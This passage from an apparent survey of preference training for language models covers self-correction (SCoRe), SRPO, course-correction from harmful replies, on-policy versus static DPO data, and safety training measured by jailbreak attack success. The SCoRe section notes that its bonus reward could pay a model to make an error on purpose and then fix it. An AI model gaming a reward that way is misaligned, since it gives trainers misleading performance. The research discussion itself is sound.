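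RESD has the model explain each failure, linking the error message to the reasoning that caused it, before the self-teacher uses that failure. The model also adds general lessons to a *playbook* that stays in the self-teacher's prompt throughout training. RESD removes lessons that the model has marked as harmful at least as often as helpful. With these additions, even without successful examples, RESD with one answer per question was more accurate on FiNER than ordinary SDPO with eight.

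The difference was much larger on Manufactoria, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language and almost never succeeded at first. RESD solved 35.80% of the test problems, while a version of SDPO that also learned from the model's successes solved 0.57%. RESD also saves correct solutions for later use and gives successes extra weight, so the explanations may not account for the whole gain.

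More feedback doesn't always help. In an experiment Song and Zheng describe, giving the self-teacher a failed attempt by the model alongside a successful one raised the average success rate over eight attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once. Another method, ROSD, limits the training signal to the region around the first error, much as Step-DPO pairs only the first faulty step.

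### Teaching a model to correct itself

Self-distillation tries to improve a model's first answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that a model can instead learn to check and correct its answers at inference time, without any feedback. They also found that supervised training on stored corrections teaches this poorly.

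"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" compares two kinds of supervised training with its own reinforcement learning method, SCoRe. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted problems from MATH, then tried again after being told that there might be an error. STaR trained the model on conversations in which it had fixed its own mistake. Pair-SFT trained it on wrong solutions, each joined to a separately written correct one. The table shows percentages of all problems, with SCoRe in the last row.

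| Training | Right on first attempt | Right on second attempt | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with added examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training failed in two ways. First, the errors in the training data did not match the model's current errors. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model learned to change little or nothing. When the training data also included examples of correct answers left unchanged, no second attempt differed from the first in whether it was correct.

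Fresh data solve only the mismatch. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on new attempts, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. The reward doesn't favour learning to correct, because a model can earn full reward either by fixing a bad first answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, y₂, and keeps the first close to what the original model would write:

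$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_2)-\beta_2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Since the model can't earn more by improving its first answer, it has to learn to improve the second. The next stage rewards both attempts, and adds a bonus to the second for any change in correctness:

$$r(y_2)+\alpha\,\big(r(y_2)-r(y_1)\big).$$

If α is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. When the reward for the first attempt is added, a model would earn more by deliberately making a mistake and correcting it than by answering correctly twice. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, because accuracy on first attempts rose to 60.0%.

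Before SCoRe training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and after training it scored 4.4 points higher. Of this 15.6-point gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model also corrected a larger share of its first-attempt mistakes, 14.5% compared with 9.5% before training.

The programming results show more actual repair. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at fixing a stored set of faulty programs (59.8% compared with 60.6%), but its second attempts on HumanEval were 1.8 points worse than its first. A model can therefore score well on stored errors and still be unable to correct the errors in its own first attempts.

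Both stages contributed to SCoRe's improvement between attempts on MATH, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their answers, and reported that it worked on three base models.

### One loss for answering and improving

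SCoRe needs new samples and a check on each one. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, instead teach revision from stored preference pairs. Their method, SRPO, trains a policy π that answers prompts and an improver π† that turns an answer y into a better one, y′. Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y'\succ y\mid x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

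where p is the probability that people prefer the revision. The inner maximisation finds the improver whose revisions people would most often prefer. The outer minimisation finds the policy whose answers leave that improver the least to do. The two penalties keep both close to the reference model.

In practice, one model does both jobs, and training needs no contest between two models. Write ρ(y′|y) for the probability of revising y into y′, divided by its probability under the reference model. The main loss on a pair is then

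$$\Big[\beta\big(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)+\log\rho(y_w\mid y_l)-\log\rho(y_l\mid y_w)\big)-1\Big]^2.$$

The first two terms are the DPO margin. The other two compare turning the worse answer into the better one with doing the reverse. Training pushes the total toward exactly 1, so the gap doesn't keep widening. An additional loss trains the model to improve a bad answer instead of repeating it, and to leave a good one unchanged.

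In theory, SRPO's solution also doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the dataset. Suppose people prefer C to A 70% of the time, C to B 75% of the time, and A to B 99% of the time. If the three answers are equally common in the data, C has the best average win rate, 65% compared with 60% for A. But if 70% of the answers are B, A's average rises to 81% and C's to only 71%. In a simulation of this case, DPO switched to favoring A, while SRPO still favored C.

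Choi and colleagues used SRPO to train LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on XSum, a different summarisation dataset. After five revisions, GPT-4 preferred SRPO's summaries to human-written ones about 90% of the time, 15 points more often than it preferred DPO's. SRPO was already 10.5 points ahead before any revision, so the revisions added less than five points to its lead. DPO's summaries did not improve when the DPO model revised them.

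The comparisons weren't errors and corrections, and they didn't come from the model under training. A corrected pair would fit the loss well, since it already contains a text to improve and an improved version of it. SCoRe's results suggest that the errors should be recent ones, but SRPO's experiments don't test this. (The surveys by Song and Zheng and by Cui and colleagues also mention an "SRPO", which is a different method that uses self-distillation on failed attempts.)

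### Stopping partway through a harmful answer

A model's ability to correct itself mid-reply can be valuable for safety, because a model that starts to give dangerous instructions can still stop. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, measured how often models did this. For each of 500 harmful requests, they started the model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer and sampled 20 short continuations. When they supplied the first ten tokens, Llama3-Instruct 8B changed course in 96% of continuations and Vicuna 7B in 16%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2-7B changed course 85% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version 17%.

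To teach a model to correct itself partway through a harmful reply, Xu and colleagues cut each of 50,000 harmful replies at four points and added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" at each cut. Llama2-Chat then completed the corrections. Xu and colleagues added a fully safe reply and the full harmful one, then ranked the six replies to each request by how early they became safe. Each request's six replies formed 15 preference pairs, for a total of 750,000.

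DPO on these pairs made Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2-7B correct themselves more often and resist four kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their general performance did not suffer. This shows that preference pairs can also teach a model to correct itself as it answers, provided that the chosen answer contains both the mistake and the recovery.

The harmful openings came from an existing dataset, so the method has the weakness that SCoRe showed in training on stored corrections. A model might learn to recover from those openings but not from ones it writes itself. The jailbreak results are encouraging on this point because the attacks draw out the model's own replies, though a model can also resist an attack by refusing from the start, without having to recover.

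*SAFER* (2025) puts the correction before the answer. The model first reasons about whether a request is safe, and preference training favours a correct judgement over a wrong one. For difficult requests, the preferred example can begin with part of the wrong judgement and then revise it. This is better for the user than a late correction because the model corrects the mistake in its reasoning, before it writes any harmful instructions.

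### Matching the method to the problem

None of these studies trained one model on the same errors in all three ways, so the choice of method has to be based on what each one requires.

Stored pairs suit corrections that are expensive to produce, such as those by human experts, because a developer can reuse them until they go out of date and doesn't need feedback on every new answer. They also suit a small model that can't use an explanation. In the Brendan Canty example, DPO can teach the model to prefer "musician" to "poet" even if the model couldn't use a critique of its reply.

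A token-level signal works better for long answers that go wrong in a few places, when each new attempt gets informative feedback. Programming is the clearest case because tests take little compute and often show where the fault is. The model has to be able to interpret the feedback, and if successes are rare, raw error messages will probably need to be explained first. The same kind of training can also use a clean version of a prompt instead of feedback, as in on-policy consistency training.

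Training a model to correct its mistakes makes sense when it can recognise mistakes that it can't reliably avoid, and when there is still time to fix them. Rewriting a faulty program takes some extra computation, but nobody has to run the first version. If the mistake is dangerous instructions that a user reads before they are corrected, it is better to prevent the error than to correct it.

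## Comparison with static datasets on general tasks

On-policy pairs take more work than a published dataset because the developer must sample and label new answers. They often beat static pairs on ordinary tests of helpfulness, instruction following and reasoning, but do worse for some models. Nearly all the comparisons use mined pairs, so they provide only indirect evidence about corrections.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

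In a fair test, only the source of the answers differs, while the prompts, number of pairs, labeller, answer quality and compute stay the same. The prompts and number of pairs are easy to match because the model can answer the static dataset's prompts. Matching the labeller takes more care because Guo and colleagues' results depended heavily on which model did the labelling. One judge should label both sets, replacing the dataset's original labels.

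Answer quality is harder to match. A weak model writes worse answers than those in a good static dataset, and a strong model may write better ones, so comparing the two sources also compares answer quality. Quality can have a large effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, improved them by 2.5%.

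A comparison at equal compute would favour static data, because a developer who doesn't have to generate answers can use the saved compute to train on more pairs or for longer. Most of the studies below don't equalise compute.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and relabelled every pair. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs with the IPO loss. For the online runs, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new answers, so the online policy had no extra information about what the golden model preferred.

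They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not at equal compute. As the divergence grew, performance first rose, then fell as the policies began to exploit flaws in their training signal. At the same divergence, the online policies generally gave better answers than those trained on static datasets. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness.

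The starting model had already undergone supervised training on all the answers in each dataset, so even the static pairs were close to on-policy at first. Most of the gap must have come from the mismatch that grew during training.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

- **The online data are more varied.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. It did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except on general chat.
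- **The online answers are better.** They trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. The result was only slightly better than the starting model.
- **The online method judges answers more accurately.** The separate preference model was indeed a better judge than the offline policy. But among offline policies, accuracy in ranking the dataset's pairs hardly predicted the quality of the answers they wrote. The online policies ranked fewer than half of those pairs correctly and still wrote better answers.
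- **The loss is at fault.** They replaced IPO with supervised training on the better answer in each pair. The gap remained, again except on general chat.
- **The models are too small.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

The case against variety is weaker than the others. With supervised training, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, and with larger policies the gap between the two narrowed on two of the three tasks tested. Light shuffling did not harm even the small policies, which fits the later finding that a developer can refresh pairs every few updates rather than at every update.

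Data close to the starting model helped offline training most. Training on pairs in which that model wrote at least one answer worked better than training on pairs written by two later versions of the online policy, even though the later answers were better and differed clearly in quality. A corrected pair meets this condition because the starting model wrote the rejected answer, but Tang and colleagues did not test corrections.

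### When the best answers are rare

How much fresh samples help also depends on how often the model already gives good answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, showed this with three artificial tasks that rewarded answers only for their length:

- In the first, shorter answers were always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best ones.
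- In the second, the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already produced often.
- In the third, shorter answers were again better, but the researchers had artificially shortened most of the answers in the preference data, so the data looked unlike the model's own output.

As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on the static pairs scored the fresh samples. Sampling more often from the current policy gave faster and better results on both tasks that rewarded short answers, but made almost no difference when the best length was the average.

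Lowering the probability of bad answers followed the same pattern, with DPO beating supervised training on the preferred answers when good answers were rare and matching it when they were common. Combining both ideas, by running DPO on pairs drawn from the current policy, worked best on the two short-answer tasks. Tajwar and colleagues also report that on-policy versions of such losses compared well with offline ones given the same training time.

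They explain these results with two measures of the distance between the policy π and the ideal policy π*. Supervised training on good answers reduces D_KL(π*‖π), which is large if π gives any good answer too little probability, so training spreads probability over all of them. On-policy reinforcement learning reduces D_KL(π‖π*), which is large if π produces answers that are very unlikely under π*. The policy can then concentrate on a few good answers, which takes less training than learning them all. DPO has a similar effect because the probability it removes from a bad answer goes disproportionately to answers that are already likely.

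A developer can use each sample for more than one update. With supervised training on the best samples, two updates per batch worked better than one, but many more did harm. PPO did as well with eight updates as with one, because it ignores samples that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

Results on these tasks may overstate how well fresh sampling works on problems with a single right answer. A model can gradually learn to write short answers because each slightly shorter answer earns a slightly higher reward. A mathematics problem may offer no such gradual increase in reward between a wrong answer and the right one, and a correction would then be more useful.

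### Answers that the data do not cover

A static dataset can't directly discourage a bad answer that appears in none of its pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a mathematical argument about *coverage*, the extent to which the data include answers that the trained policy might give. They measure a policy by its expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

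$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model writes A half the time and B the other half, and never writes C, so a dataset sampled from it contains only A and B. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of A and B almost perfectly, but each is too low by 0.01. If β is 0.1, the policy gives each answer only e^(−0.01/0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The missing 9.5% goes to C, which may be nonsense. Since the reference model never writes C, the penalty is infinite and J is minus infinity.

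An online method samples from the policy itself, so C would appear in about one answer in ten, and the penalty would push its probability back down.

Real language models give every answer some probability, so the general result uses a ratio. Let K be the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over a set of policies, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned rewards on answers from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that

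$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(K_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{online}})\le O\big(K_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

K_all covers every possible policy, while K_near covers only those within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If the reference model gives some answer a log-probability of −200, K_all is at least e^200, and the guarantee for DPO is too loose to be useful. K_near is never larger than K_all, but it can also be very large, so the bounds don't show how much better online training will be in practice.

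Song and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from applying the penalty to whatever the policy currently writes, which is impossible with shuffled old data. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that better data coverage did not explain the gap, but they tested whether a greater variety of answers helps offline training.

Song and colleagues used the argument to design HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization). It applies the DPO loss to static pairs and uses answers sampled from the current policy only to calculate the KL penalty, so those answers need no labels. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 44.4% with DPO and 50.5% with HyPO, and HyPO's KL divergence was lower (49 compared with 69). For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after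 DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

Developers can therefore get at least some of the benefit of online training without new pairs. If human corrections are expensive, a developer could keep the existing set fixed and add unlabelled samples from the current model, although Song and colleagues did not try this with corrections.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) extends the theory to DPO with a new on-policy batch for every update. If the batches are large enough, each update produces a policy that covers the best answers better than the previous one, so the next update has a smaller error.

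### Why the better choice depends on the model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, came closer to the fair test described above. For about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, they compared static pairs, made from the dataset's answers, with on-policy pairs, made from two answers by the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets. They trained each model with DPO for one or two rounds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

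| Model | Before training | Static | On-policy | Static twice | Static, then on-policy | On-policy twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

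One round of training on on-policy pairs improved Llama by 9.45 points, compared with 3.14 for static pairs. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from on-policy pairs as from static pairs. But after a round on static pairs, Zephyr gained far more from its own answers than from a second round on the same static data. Many of the differences for the weakest models, Phi-2 and Pythia, could be chance, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts and a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

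Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the *preference injection* stage, the model hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and benefits from diverse pairs. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already produces fairly good answers and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of who wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama-3. Its answers were better than UltraFeedback's, but the two answers in each pair were more alike. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did and much less than UltraFeedback did. After Zephyr had been trained for a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own answers added 12.5, and more UltraFeedback data added 3.0.

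The Llama dataset is off-policy for Zephyr, so its improvement in the second round supports the idea that quality matters more at that stage. The further advantage of Zephyr's own answers is harder to interpret, because without the correction for length the two datasets gave almost the same win rate (37.0% for the Llama pairs and 36.9% for Zephyr's own).

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which stage a model has reached. It has four steps:

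1. The current model writes two answers to each of 2,000 prompts.
2. The developer takes the static dataset's two answers to the same prompts.
3. The preference model compares each of the model's answers with each static answer, making four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the model is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own answers. Otherwise, it should train on the static pairs.

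The theory behind the test treats the preference model's judgements as if they came from an ideal distribution of text, in which better answers are more likely. The developer wants to know whether the current model or the static data is closer to that distribution. Text from the two sources is usually very different, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source's answers have a higher probability under that source than the other's answers do. Counting how often the preference model chooses each source's answers is then enough to show which source agrees with it more.

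Before training, the model's answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr, 35% for Qwen, 23% for Phi-2 and 22% for Pythia. So the test picked the better dataset for all five models in the first round, although Pythia got worse on both. The test used about 3% of the compute of one training epoch. It was clearly wrong after Zephyr had trained on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then won 58% of comparisons, but training on static pairs added 8.5 points, while a second round on its own answers added only 5.5.

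The test mostly measures which answers the judge prefers, so a simpler reading of these results is that a model should train on its own answers once they are at least as good as the available alternatives. This reading would also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that on-policy data beat off-policy data for Llama but not for the weaker Mistral.

The two-stage account also mostly held with another preference loss, SLiC-HF. In one exception, Llama's win rate fell to 12.7% when it trained on static pairs and then on its own pairs, a sequence that had worked well with DPO.

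### Learning from the difference between weak answers

Static pairs can work well even when neither answer is especially good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could already write an answer as good as the better one.

In the simplest experiment, Llama-3.2-3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before further training. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught the model to use more headings rather than to use three. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading.

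An example from Song and colleagues' paper helps explain how this can happen. Three answers have the features y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1), and a model scores each by the inner product of its features with the weights w. With w = (1, 1), the answers are equally likely. Suppose the data contain only y₁ and y₂, with y₂ preferred. DPO moves w in the direction y₂ − y₁ = (−½, ½). If w reaches (0, 2), the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred answer has become less likely, and y₃, which appears in no pair, has become more likely. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier, but here it helps if y₃ is the best answer.

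Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a simple classifier. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. With suitable training settings, it improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 s>0,$$

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing mistakes. In problems with many dimensions, s is usually close to zero. A student with α₀ = 0.8, which is right about 80% of the time, can therefore learn from teachers with α_c = 0.3 and α_r = 0.1, which are right about 60% and 53% of the time. The useful first term shrinks as the student approaches perfection.

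The larger experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The original Tülu 3 preference data used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated every chosen answer with Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one with Qwen2.5-1.5B, without using a judge.

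| Preference data | Average of 11 tests | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 78.6 |

IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The pairs that took fewer resources to produce matched the others on average, although the policy being trained had written neither answer. OLMo 3's developers later used similar pairs. The rise in sycophancy described earlier shows that a model can also learn unwanted differences between the two sources.

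Geng and colleagues then made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Results improved as the average difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tülu, helped less than the quality difference would suggest. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as Tülu, better ones added little. In supervised training, however, better answers kept improving results.

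This suggests that a correction doesn't have to be perfect if it is clearly better than the error and not much worse than the model's usual work. A correction from a very strong model may be unnecessary for general tasks. But two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. That problem should not arise when the rejected answer is the model's own confirmed error.

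Only one experiment used the trained model's own answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised its average over eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. This shows that a model's own answers can serve as the preferred answers in training pairs, but the gain is small and the study did not compare on-policy pairs with static ones.

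### Corrected pairs against static data

Only the last three rows of the next table involve corrected pairs. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 unless the row gives another measure.

| Study | Kind of pair | Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Mined | T5, 770 million parameters | Online or offline, at equal KL divergence | Online better on all four tasks |
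| Tajwar and colleagues | Mined | Language models on length tasks | On-policy or offline DPO | On-policy better if good answers are rare, otherwise similar |
| Song and colleagues | Static, with unlabelled fresh samples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HyPO or DPO | 30.7 or 28.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Mined | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | On-policy or static | 34.0 or 27.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Mined | Zephyr-7B | On-policy or static | 13.7 or 20.8 |
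| Geng and colleagues | Other models' answers | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Weak pairs or Tülu 3 data | 63.4 or 63.0 (average of 11 tests) |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (CLAIR) | **Corrected** | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Corrections or UltraFeedback, both with DPO | Gains of 0.55 or 1.10 in June, 5.05 or 4.30 in August (MixEval-Hard) |
| Lee and colleagues (SGPO) | **Corrected** | Qwen2.5-7B | Corrections or UltraFeedback | 25.2 or 9.2 |
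| Rao and colleagues (PACE) | **Corrected** and mined | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | With corrections or with two-sample mining alone | 0.5 to 0.9 points better (mathematics) |

CLAIR comes closest to a fair comparison of corrections with a static dataset, because both used the same UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, neither corrections nor the static dataset had a consistent advantage. With the best loss for each, corrections scored 4.95 points higher on one version of the test and 1.15 points higher on the other. SGPO's lead was much larger, partly because it had help from GPT-4 Turbo. PACE did not include a comparison with a dataset from other models.

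### Keeping earlier abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. On-policy data might reduce this forgetting, because training on text that a model already tends to write should change it less. Tang and colleagues found that online policies improved more for the same KL divergence, which is consistent with this idea, but they didn't test whether the models lost other abilities.

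The training loss seems to matter at least as much as the source of the answers. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of answers from weaker models. Supervised training on the chosen answers lowered the model's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71.8 to 65.7. DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5 and MMLU to 72.0. Supervised training on Llama's own answers lowered the average only to 62.7, but those answers were also better than the weaker models' and responded to different prompts, so their source may not explain the smaller drop.

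*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, also found no catastrophic forgetting when EuroLLM-9B was trained with DPO on off-policy pairs, which were generated by aya-3B. However, the model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing. With self-generated pairs, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to on-policy data rather than data quality, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, so quality could still have contributed.

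Smaller losses can occur with either kind of data. In Song and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.9% to 73.6% after DPO and to 73.8% after HyPO, so the fresh samples barely helped there. Its average MT-Bench score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but only to 8.09 after HyPO.

The choice of prompts can outweigh any protection that fresh answers provide. In Lanchantin and colleagues' run on general requests, the model became worse at mathematics. A developer who wants a model to keep an ability should therefore include prompts that use it and test for it after each round.

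## Effects on safety, honesty and generalisation

Correcting a model's recorded mistakes is useful mainly if the model then avoids similar mistakes elsewhere. In the Brendan Canty example, a developer trains the model to stand by "musician" when a user doubts it without giving evidence. The lesson could carry over in four ways:

- to new prompts, if the model also stands by its correct answers to other questions;
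- to new formats, if it also resists a false claim on a web page it is reading, or one that a user repeats over a long conversation;
- to new behaviours, if it also becomes less likely to deceive users or help with harmful requests;
- through later training, if the improvement survives when the developer goes on to train the model for something else, such as programming.

Few safety studies test all of these, and none of the studies below isolates the effect of corrected pairs. They use mined or mixed-source pairs, self-distillation, or supervised training on revised answers.

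### Safety pairs from different writers

On general tasks, the better source of answers depended on the model, but *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger and more consistent difference between sources in safety training. The study compared seven ways of building preference pairs for six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first had supervised training on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then DPO training on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.

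The researchers tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench set. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks. A reward model picked the answers labelled best and worst in the table.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average of six models | Lowest and highest |
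|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3 | 1–29 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| The dataset's preferred answer | The dataset's rejected answer | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 |
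| The dataset's preferred answer | The model's own | 56.5 | 31–69 |

The first row shows mined pairs and the last three show mixed-source pairs. Mined pairs gave the lowest attack success for all six models, and Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful prompts from a second dataset. Attack success for the original human-labelled static pairs fell between the results for mined and mixed-source pairs.

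The mixed-source pairs may have given poor results partly because there was no check that the preferred answer was better. The model's own answer was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal, so DPO could have made the model less likely to refuse in its own words. The pool of 11 models also contained answers from GPT-4o and four larger open models, but a reward model was used to select the better answer, and attack success was 22.2%. Checking the pairs may therefore explain more of the gap between 54% and 14% than which model wrote the preferred answers. The comparison can't confirm this, because the pooled pairs also had different rejected answers.

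The ranking of the recipes also depends on how attack success is measured. On a cruder measure, which counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, the pool of 11 models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the model's own answers. Models trained on their own answers apparently often avoided serious harm without using a standard refusal phrase. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better measure, but the advantage of mined pairs over a well-checked pool is less certain than their advantage over unchecked mixed-source pairs.

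These results compare the recipes with each other, not with the models before preference training, so they don't show whether the mixed-source pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

The winning pairs also came from ranking responses rather than correcting them. If a model always complies with a harmful request, mining its own responses can't produce a safe answer for the chosen side, but a correction can. If it always refuses, mining produces pairs of two refusals, which can lead to likelihood displacement, whereas a loop that corrects only confirmed failures would skip the prompt. Both are reasons to expect corrections to work well here, but Wang and colleagues didn't test corrections.

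Their general results came from separate training runs, with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. On any given model, the recipes' average scores over five tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by no more than two points. The averages hide larger differences on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For every model, training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than training on the model's own pairs. The recipe that best resisted harmful requests was thus not the best for truthfulness. Since the safety runs used other prompts, the general scores don't show how much ability the models from those runs kept.

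### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues think the mixed-source pairs failed because their two answers differed in too many superficial ways. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high with the model's own answers.

A loss near zero leaves the model little more to learn. For a pair with loss L, the weight in the DPO gradient is

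$$\text{weight} = 1 - e^{-L}.$$

The gradient weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when the loss L reaches 0.01. If the model can reach that loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, training nearly stops before the model has learned much about which requests are harmful.

To measure how easy the answers were to tell apart, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise chosen answers. Such a classifier turns each answer y into a list of numbers φ(y) and calculates

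$$p(\text{chosen}) = \sigma\big(w\cdot\varphi(y)+b\big),$$

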